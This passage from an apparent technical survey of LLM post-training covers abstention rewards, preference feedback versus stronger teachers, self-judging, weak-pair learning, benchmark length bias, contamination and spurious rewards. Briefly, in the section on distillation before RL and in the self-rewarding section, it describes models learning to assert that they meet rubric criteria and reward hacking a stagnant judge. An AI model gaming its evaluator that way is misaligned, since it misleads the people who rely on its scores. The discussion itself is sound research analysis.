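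Several projects adjust this setting more finely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets it for each question. It first estimates how often a version of the model that can't abstain gets the question right, then gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that this version usually gets wrong. If the model starts to abstain too much or too little during training, the reward changes to correct this. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence, and aims to discourage needless abstentions as well as errors. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop partway through its reasoning, and the reward for stopping controls how often it does so.

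Training can also reward more helpful abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a 3B model a basic reward for declining an unanswerable question and an additional reward if it correctly explains what is missing.

Users could also choose the balance themselves. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral 7B to write biographies in which a requested share of the facts is correct. They used SFT instead of reinforcement learning, and made the training answers by deleting the facts in which the model had the least confidence. The model met requests for 100% accuracy 23.6% of the time, up from zero. It met requests for 90% only 12.6% of the time, although any fully correct biography would also have met that target. The model had learned to be cautious more than it had learned to match the requested accuracy.

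### Why false claims persist

Rewarding abstention is based on the assumption that a model makes things up when it doesn't know the answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found many errors about things that models know. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which person it was. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact by itself.

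Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations from pretraining that override a detail in the prompt. For example, a model may advise walking to a car wash because it is only 50 meters away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 such everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A reward for abstaining may do little to reduce these errors, since a model following a strong association has no obvious reason to be uncertain.

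Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that teaching a model to say "I don't know" merely conceals hallucination. Chen, Asai and colleagues' results support part of this criticism, because training added little to their model's knowledge. When the model had to answer every PopQA question, its accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6%. But "conceals" is too harsh, because answering "I don't know" does not mislead the user.

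Liu, Lv and colleagues instead correct the knowledge itself during an extra stage of pretraining. They find the false answers to which a model assigns the highest probability, then combine ordinary next-token training with DPO to make the true answer more probable than those. This raised the Qwen3 8B base model's accuracy on PopQA from 16.3% to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% for next-token training alone. The method requires a known correct answer for every fact it teaches, so it can't replace abstention on questions that developers did not anticipate.

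## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of a stronger teacher

Many open chat models, including Zephyr, first imitated GPT-3.5 and then trained on GPT-4's judgments. Zephyr's scores rose in the second stage, but that stage introduced both feedback and a stronger teacher, and imitating GPT-4 might have helped just as much. The two effects are especially hard to separate in Zephyr's case because GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the second stage.

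### Imitating the judge

Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for answers instead of judgments. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and trained each base model in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's judgments for the other 90%
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

The study used only 10% of the training examples for SFT because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first examples and hardly at all after that. The design favored feedback in two ways. GPT-4 used the same instructions to choose the preferred answers for training and to evaluate the trained models, so the feedback trained models to meet the exact criteria they would be tested on. Each DPO pair also contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training, which worked better than two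 answers from the model.

Feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points for most base models, though by much less for Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat feedback for every base model. The result was similar when Claude was both teacher and judge. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the judgments, feedback added little or nothing.

The paper attributes the gains from feedback almost entirely to using a weaker model as the teacher than as the judge. The experiment does not fully support this claim. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 wrote none of the training answers, so its choices as judge alone produced the 10-point gain. However, training on GPT-4's own answers worked at least as well and was simpler.

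The runs with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge are also a narrow test of judging. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a much weaker model, and GPT-4 probably rated its own answer higher nearly every time. If so, its judgments added almost no information beyond which model wrote each answer.

### Why feedback fell short

Llama 7B might have gained so little because its own answers made poor training pairs. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors in brackets.

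| Model trained | On pairs with Llama 7B's answers | On pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 (1.76) | 47.6 (1.76) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 (1.64) | 71.1 (1.60) |

Switching datasets changed each model's score by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while switching base models changed the score by 23.5 points with either dataset. The base model therefore mattered far more than the source of the answers in the pairs. But if these pairs followed the paper's usual design, half of the answers in both datasets came from GPT-3.5, so switching datasets replaced only some of the answers.

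A simulation illustrates another possible reason. A model chooses among 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. A teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labeled by a perfect judge. The copy that imitates the teacher gets a higher reward on average, although its choices vary more.

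The formula for the best model under a KL penalty explains why. It multiplies the student's original probability for an action with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the simulation sets $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose, for illustration, that the student picks a typical action, with reward 0.4, 4% of the time and a good one, with reward 0.8, one time in a million. Training multiplies the odds of the good action relative to the typical one by $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55, but the typical action is still over 700 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ would help if the learned reward were accurate, but the reward model has little data on the good actions because the student has hardly ever tried them.

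This explanation fits the runs with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, where the pairs contained no answers as good as GPT-4's. It doesn't explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was the teacher, because those pairs included GPT-4's answers.

### How far the result extends

Sharma and colleagues measured chat quality on one benchmark, using offline DPO and base models available by early 2024. They truncated training examples to 512 tokens, including the prompt. They did not test harmlessness, mathematics or factual accuracy, and other studies of the last two have found different results.

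In mathematics, GPT-4 both wrote WizardMath's SFT answers and marked its solution steps, yet PPO with the step scores still added more than four points on GSM8K and MATH. Imitating a better source can also make a model less factually accurate. Lin and colleagues found this with Llama 2 7B after SFT on biographies written with Wikipedia. A developer can't assume that a stronger teacher will replace feedback in these areas.

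The result is also weak evidence about human feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people asked to write thousands of answers often write mediocre ones but can still recognize better ones. If so, their comparisons contain information that their written answers lack. GPT-4's written answers are already good, so its comparisons add less.

### Judges that are not stronger

A more direct way to remove the confound is to use a weak judge. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, with DPO on part of Anthropic's human preference data. They then had it label the remaining pairs, marking the answer with the higher implicit DPO reward as preferred.

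According to a separate reward model, models up to 100 times the size of the weak model learned about as much from its labels as from the original human ones, and sometimes more. A 1.3B student did nearly equally well with OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B or Llama 3 8B as the judge, and sometimes did better with OPT-125M than with GPT-4. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred the models trained on weak labels to those trained on human labels about half the time. A comparison with so few prompts could miss a difference of up to 10 points.

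These results show that a judge can be much weaker than the model it trains. But OPT-125M was trained on human labels, while GPT-4 was only given a prompt, so the results don't show that a small model can judge well without such training. The trained judges also had an advantage because their training data came from the same group of annotators.

The judge's size matters more when it has no such training. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-Chat models as judges for a 7B model. The judge first answers the user's request itself, then criticizes two other answers using its own as a reference, and picks the one it considers best for humanity. It repeats the comparison with the two answers in reverse order, and a majority vote decides.

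With this method, reward models trained on the 13B judge's labels agreed with people 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a standard AI feedback prompt. The 70B judge reached 79.5% with the standard prompt, so the extra steps made up for most of the difference in size. On helpfulness data alone, accuracy was 67.8% with a 7B judge, 75.9% with 13B and 81.1% with 70B. The better results came from judges larger than the model being trained. Bao and colleagues compared their finished models mainly with models trained on other kinds of AI feedback, so their results don't show whether training on feedback works better than imitation.

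### Models that judge themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a 5-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair. After training on 3,964 pairs, the model repeated the process to produce another 6,942.

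| | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

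No stronger model wrote or ranked the training answers, so a stronger teacher can't account for the rise in chat scores. Claude 2 only helped choose when to stop training, and Llama-2-Chat 70B only wrote the new prompts. But the model's answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rates.

They also tried imitation, adding 11,254 of the model's own top-scoring answers to the SFT data. The resulting model won 29% of direct comparisons with the ordinary SFT model and lost 30%. The model's own answers helped only when DPO paired good ones with worse ones. Zephyr's developers had found the same difference between imitation and DPO using other models' answers.

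Self-judging has been less successful where the model is a poor judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions of the method did badly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. The judge may also stop improving while the answers keep changing, which makes reward hacking more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding as a remedy, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the better ones.

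Models can also learn to judge from reference answers. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, had models rate their own answers by comparing them with a reference, then trained judges that no longer needed one. Using such a judge to pick the best of 32 answers raised WizardLM 13B's AlpacaEval score from 89.2% to 92.5%. This shows that the judge can pick out good answers without GPT-4's scores, but the experiment didn't train a model on the judge's choices. RLAIF-V did train OmniLMM 12B on its own judgments, which reduced its mistakes about pictures.

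### Learning from two weak models

If preference training works by contrast, the preferred answers may not need to be very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer before this training. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

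The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses and continued far beyond the examples. A pair of weak responses can improve a stronger model in this way, but the 81 headings show that the model can also overshoot badly.

They then started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT and replaced the preference data that GPT-4o had judged with new pairs of answers. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. No judge compared the two answers. In the table, brackets give the score of the model that wrote the preferred answers.

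| Preference data | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 (66.2) | 39.9 (41.6) | 15.8 (7.2) | 59.3 (45.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 (75.7) | 40.9 (39.6) | 24.9 (18.7) | 61.1 (55.5) |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 (77.7) | 42.6 (63.1) | 36.1 (17.8) | 63.4 (57.5) |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

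Training on the best weak pair gave slightly better results than training on the original data. Geng and colleagues describe the pair's preferred answers as coming from a model no stronger than the one in training, which is true on average but not for every skill. Qwen2.5 3B scored twice as high on MATH as Tülu 3 did, so part of the gain could come from a stronger teacher. The GSM8K results with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B are harder to explain this way, because both models scored lower on GSM8K than Tülu 3, yet training on their answers raised its score by 3.8 and 5.5 points, respectively.

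GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for labels that always favored the larger model's answer. The preference stage clearly helped, but using GPT-4o as the judge contributed almost nothing to the average.

Geng and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation using a simple classifier. They represent each model as a direction in space and measure its accuracy by the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Suppose the better teacher has a cosine of 0.3, the worse one 0.1 and the student 0.6. Imitating either teacher pulls the student toward a less accurate model. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the two teachers (each scaled to length 1), which has a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in the true direction. This difference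 also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own. The student therefore improves for a while, until longer training makes it copy the errors too.

Training on pairs of answers that differ in quality does not always improve a model. Training Tülu 3 with DPO on answers from Qwen2.5 72B paired with answers from the 32B or 14B version made it worse than it had been after SFT. DPO lowered the probability of both answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this trained the model away from good answers, since even the rejected ones were better than its own.

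DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model also helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but Tülu 3 had already been trained on many answers from GPT-4o and human writers, and may have had little left to gain from another teacher. Olmo 3 Think had reached a similar point, and further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues found that after DPO it solved more AIME problems even with up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO had done more than make its usual answers more reliable.

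### Tests from 2026

Later tests of weak pairs have given mixed results. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs of reasoning answers from a 7B and a 3B model helped about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. But in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered Qwen3 8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so their answers differed in more than quality.

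*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a broader failure. Training on judged answers from several models improved every model tested, on average. Training on answers from Qwen3 4B paired with answers from Qwen3 0.6B made half of the models worse and helped the others much less, if at all. This is the best recent evidence for using a judge, but the judged answers also came from a wider range of models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of judging from the effect of variety.

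Studies of online training have started to vary the judge while keeping everything else fixed. *QUBRIC* (2026) did this for rubric-based training and found that a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B judge and a leading proprietary one. The proprietary judge also favored longer answers, so the model trained with it reached the length limit more often. The study did not vary the teacher, because regenerating its training data would have cost too much.

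*OPD Before RL* (2026) varied how the student learned from its teacher before rubric training and used the same judge throughout. In SFT, the student copied fixed answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. Feedback later improved the student less after long SFT than after on-policy distillation.

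The paper also describes how imitation can corrupt the feedback. Its SFT teacher saw the rubric and was instructed to maximize the score, so its answers could include claims that they met the criteria. A student can learn to make such claims, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them if the judge takes them as evidence. The effects of teacher and feedback therefore don't simply add up, and a developer needs to test them together.

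### The control experiment

A developer who wants to know what the feedback contributed should train the same base model in six ways:

| Training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on the usual teacher's answers | The starting point |
| The same, then preference training | The total gain from the second stage |
| The same, then SFT on only the preferred answers | Whether new text to imitate explains the gain |
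| The same, then preference training with the labels shuffled | Whether the judge's choices matter |
| SFT on the judge's own answers | Whether imitating the judge works as well |
| SFT on the judge's own answers, then preference training | Whether feedback still helps when the teacher is as strong as the judge |

All six versions should use the same prompts. To shuffle the labels, the developer swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. If one model wrote most of the preferred answers, another version should label the pairs only by which model wrote each answer, as Geng and colleagues did by model size. The judge is worth using only if its labels give better results than these.

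At least some of the preference pairs should contain two answers from the model being trained. Those pairs bring no outside text into the second stage, so any gain from them has to come from the choice between answers.

The evaluator should be a different model from the judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained with judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters and scored the results with a separate model of 120 billion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a trusted "gold-standard" judge both to label training data for smaller judges and to evaluate the models trained with those judges. This can show whether a model scores higher with its own judge without improving by the gold standard, although the results inherit any bias in that standard. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as judge and evaluator, which gives feedback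 an advantage, so their setup is acceptable for showing that feedback fails to help but poor for showing that it succeeds.

Each version also needs its own settings, because poor tuning can make useful feedback look useless. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. When the model was first trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs, its accuracy fell below the SFT model's. The cause was a mechanism for balancing the load between subnetworks, which had changed the top choice of subnetwork for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, the top choice changed for 5% of tokens, and the same pairs improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning.

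Finally, the test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, two models with win rates near 50% must differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Directly comparing the two models' answers to each prompt can detect smaller differences. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much scores vary between training runs.

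## Checking that the benchmark shows a real gain

Even when controls show that feedback raised a model's score, the model may not have improved. Evaluator models can give longer answers higher scores, test questions can leak into training data, some base models score higher after training with almost any reward, and scores on small benchmarks are noisy.

### Answer length

Models usually write longer answers after DPO. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO lengthened Tülu 2's average AlpacaEval answer from 1,248 to 1,437 characters at 7B and from 1,011 to 1,414 at 70B. Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice as long as those of the 7B Tülu 2 model after DPO, but its win rate was only 1.2 points higher.

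A longer answer may deserve its higher score if it contains more useful information. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much length alone matters by asking the same models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with its own and picks the better one. The table gives win rates for concise, normal and detailed answers.

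| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Ordinary | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ordinary | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
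| | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

One added sentence in the prompt let GPT-4 Turbo beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a formula to the evaluator's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

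Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The fitted number $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the evaluator's choice. The last term accounts for how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline. After fitting, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted wins over all 805 instructions.

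For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline ($\theta = 0$, and no effect of the instruction) and $\phi = 1$. It wins $\sigma(\tanh 1) = 68\%$ of the time if its answers are one standard deviation longer, and 72% if they are two standard deviations longer. The second figure is only slightly higher because the tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

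On the public leaderboard, this correction hurt several open models that had been trained on preferences. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, and most models with shorter answers gained points, so a model's rank is more informative than the change in its score.

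The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a difference that large could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

Length control reduces length bias but doesn't remove it. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out things the user needs. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that asking a Llama 3 8B model for different lengths was enough to move its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Developers should therefore publish answer lengths along with the length-controlled score.

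### Evaluators that favor related models

An evaluator may also prefer its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models evaluate the same answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator | Mistral Large as evaluator | Claude 3 Opus as evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| Mistral Large | 32.7 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
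| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2 | 34.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 28.9 | 16.7 |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. It also scored the other three models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, by an average of 6.9 points, so about 6 points look like self-preference. Claude 3 Opus scored itself 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, and scored the other three models 2.6 to 9.7 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. These biases are large enough to create or hide a typical gain from DPO, but they didn't change the order of the models. Mistral Large still ranked Claude 3 Opus above itself.

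Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on ratings from GPT-4, which is also their evaluator, so they could also score well because they learned what GPT-4 likes. The table above doesn't measure this effect, but the results for Tülu 2 suggest that this effect or length bias can outweigh GPT-4's preference for its own answers. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate of 91.2%, compared with 95.1% for Tülu 2 70B after DPO and 95.8% for Xwin-LM 70B, another open model. Yet GPT-4 led Tülu 2 and Xwin-LM by 13.6 and 16.4 points respectively on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and by 23.5 and 29.5 points on GSM8K. Both open models also wrote longer answers than GPT-4.

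Scores from an evaluator model can also rise while accuracy or safety gets worse. Zephyr beat the 7B Tülu 2 model on AlpacaEval but produced far more toxic text. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training a model with DPO for helpfulness made GPT-4 prefer the model's answers more often, but the biographies the model wrote became less accurate.

A benchmark's agreement with human votes is only limited evidence that a gain is real. A correlation of 0.98 across models of very different quality doesn't show that a two- or three-point difference between versions of one model is meaningful. Dubois and colleagues also warn that Chatbot Arena's voters may pay more attention to surface features than to facts. A second evaluator from another company helps, but a developer also needs tests scored without a model, or fact checks and safety tests aimed at the likely failures.

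### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. Ivison and colleagues noticed this and left TruthfulQA out when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues had reported a TruthfulQA score for Zephyr, which was trained on the same dataset.

This is worse than only seeing the questions, because DPO also trained the model to prefer the answers GPT-4 had rated higher, partly for truthfulness. A higher TruthfulQA score after such training might reflect a general improvement in truthfulness or only better answers to these questions.

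#### A new version of GSM8K

In mathematics, developers can write new problems like the old ones and check whether models score as well on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. People could hardly tell the two sets apart. They picked out the one new problem among five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set is no harder.

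Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of this gap is about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is clearly real, but a drop of 2 points may be due to chance. Mistral and Microsoft's Phi models did consistently worse on the new set, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Overfitted models could still reason, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

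The Mistral 7B model that Math-Shepherd trained with step scores was among the most overfitted, so some of its improvement on GSM8K from PPO may not extend to new problems. Overfitted models tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions, a sign of memorization, but this one assigned them a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model picked up information about how to solve GSM8K problems from the reward model. Training on GSM8K's training problems may also simply have specialized the model in their style. Mistral models generally did worse on GSM1k, so only a GSM1k score from before PPO could show how much the feedback contributed.

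#### MATH and the Qwen models

Many recent studies of reinforcement learning use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
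| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets are newer than the models, and neither model could complete any problem from them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and answered it correctly.

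*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) lists GSM8K and MATH among the declared sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Using a benchmark's training problems is normal, but MATH-500 consists of test problems. Comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning doesn't remove the effect of contamination, because the training can make a model better at retrieving answers it has already seen. This is a reason to be cautious about the large gain Li and Ng measured for Qwen2.5-7B on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

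Newer problems can reveal such effects. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. Oat-Zero scored higher than the base model on MATH-500 (79.4% vs. 64.3%) and AIME 2024 (28.0% vs. 20.7%), but about the same on AIME 2025 (8.8% vs. 8.7%). AIME 2025 is also harder for these models and has only 30 problems, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

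### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions under five different rewards. The table shows the change in MATH-500 score, in percentage points, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
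|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every answer) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On AIME 2025, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

These results did not carry over to other model families. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues tested mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved even when only wrong answers did. A developer who tested a new judge or reward model only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore report a large gain even if the labels were no better than random.

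#### How a random reward can change a model

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so without clipping, random rewards should push every answer up and down equally often. Wu and colleagues give an example with a clipping limit of 20% and a token whose probability starts at 0.85. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks any further push down but still allows a push up. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks a push up. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping restricts both directions equally. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already does most confidently.

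Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

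When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave the same steady improvement. Some of these runs got better and others got worse, apparently by chance.

#### Whether memorization explains it

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to memorized problems. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding errors made performance collapse.

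Their conclusion that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the explanation is too strong, because contamination was not the only thing that changed. The new problems require long decimal calculations instead of competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, whereas the reward for MATH was all-or-nothing. The model may have had no useful behavior for training to strengthen on such problems.

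Other studies disagree in similar ways. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards activate stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the roles of the starting model and the prompt. In its experiments, one version of OLMo 2 changed more than another when both were trained on the same answers and random rewards. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) mentions gains on models outside the Qwen family and a finding that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and considers the question open.

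#### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain comes from how Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model. They reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and 70.8% after training with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model, using settings tuned for it. From that starting score, the gain would be about 6.5 points instead of 21.4, although the two groups' test settings differ too much for an exact comparison.

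Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the chat template, a fixed format for questions and answers. The untrained model scored far higher without the template than with it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team as the random-reward study, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random-reward training did.

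Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the base model gets a few worked examples in its prompt. These examples take almost no effort to add, and a model that can't beat this baseline probably learned little from training beyond the expected format.

### Random variation

Differences in prompts and settings are only one source of noise in benchmark scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, changing one factor at a time.

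| What changed | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, which controls how varied the sampling is | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling | 8 points |
| Type of computer | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software (two models tested) | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Most models' scores varied much less between seeds on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024.

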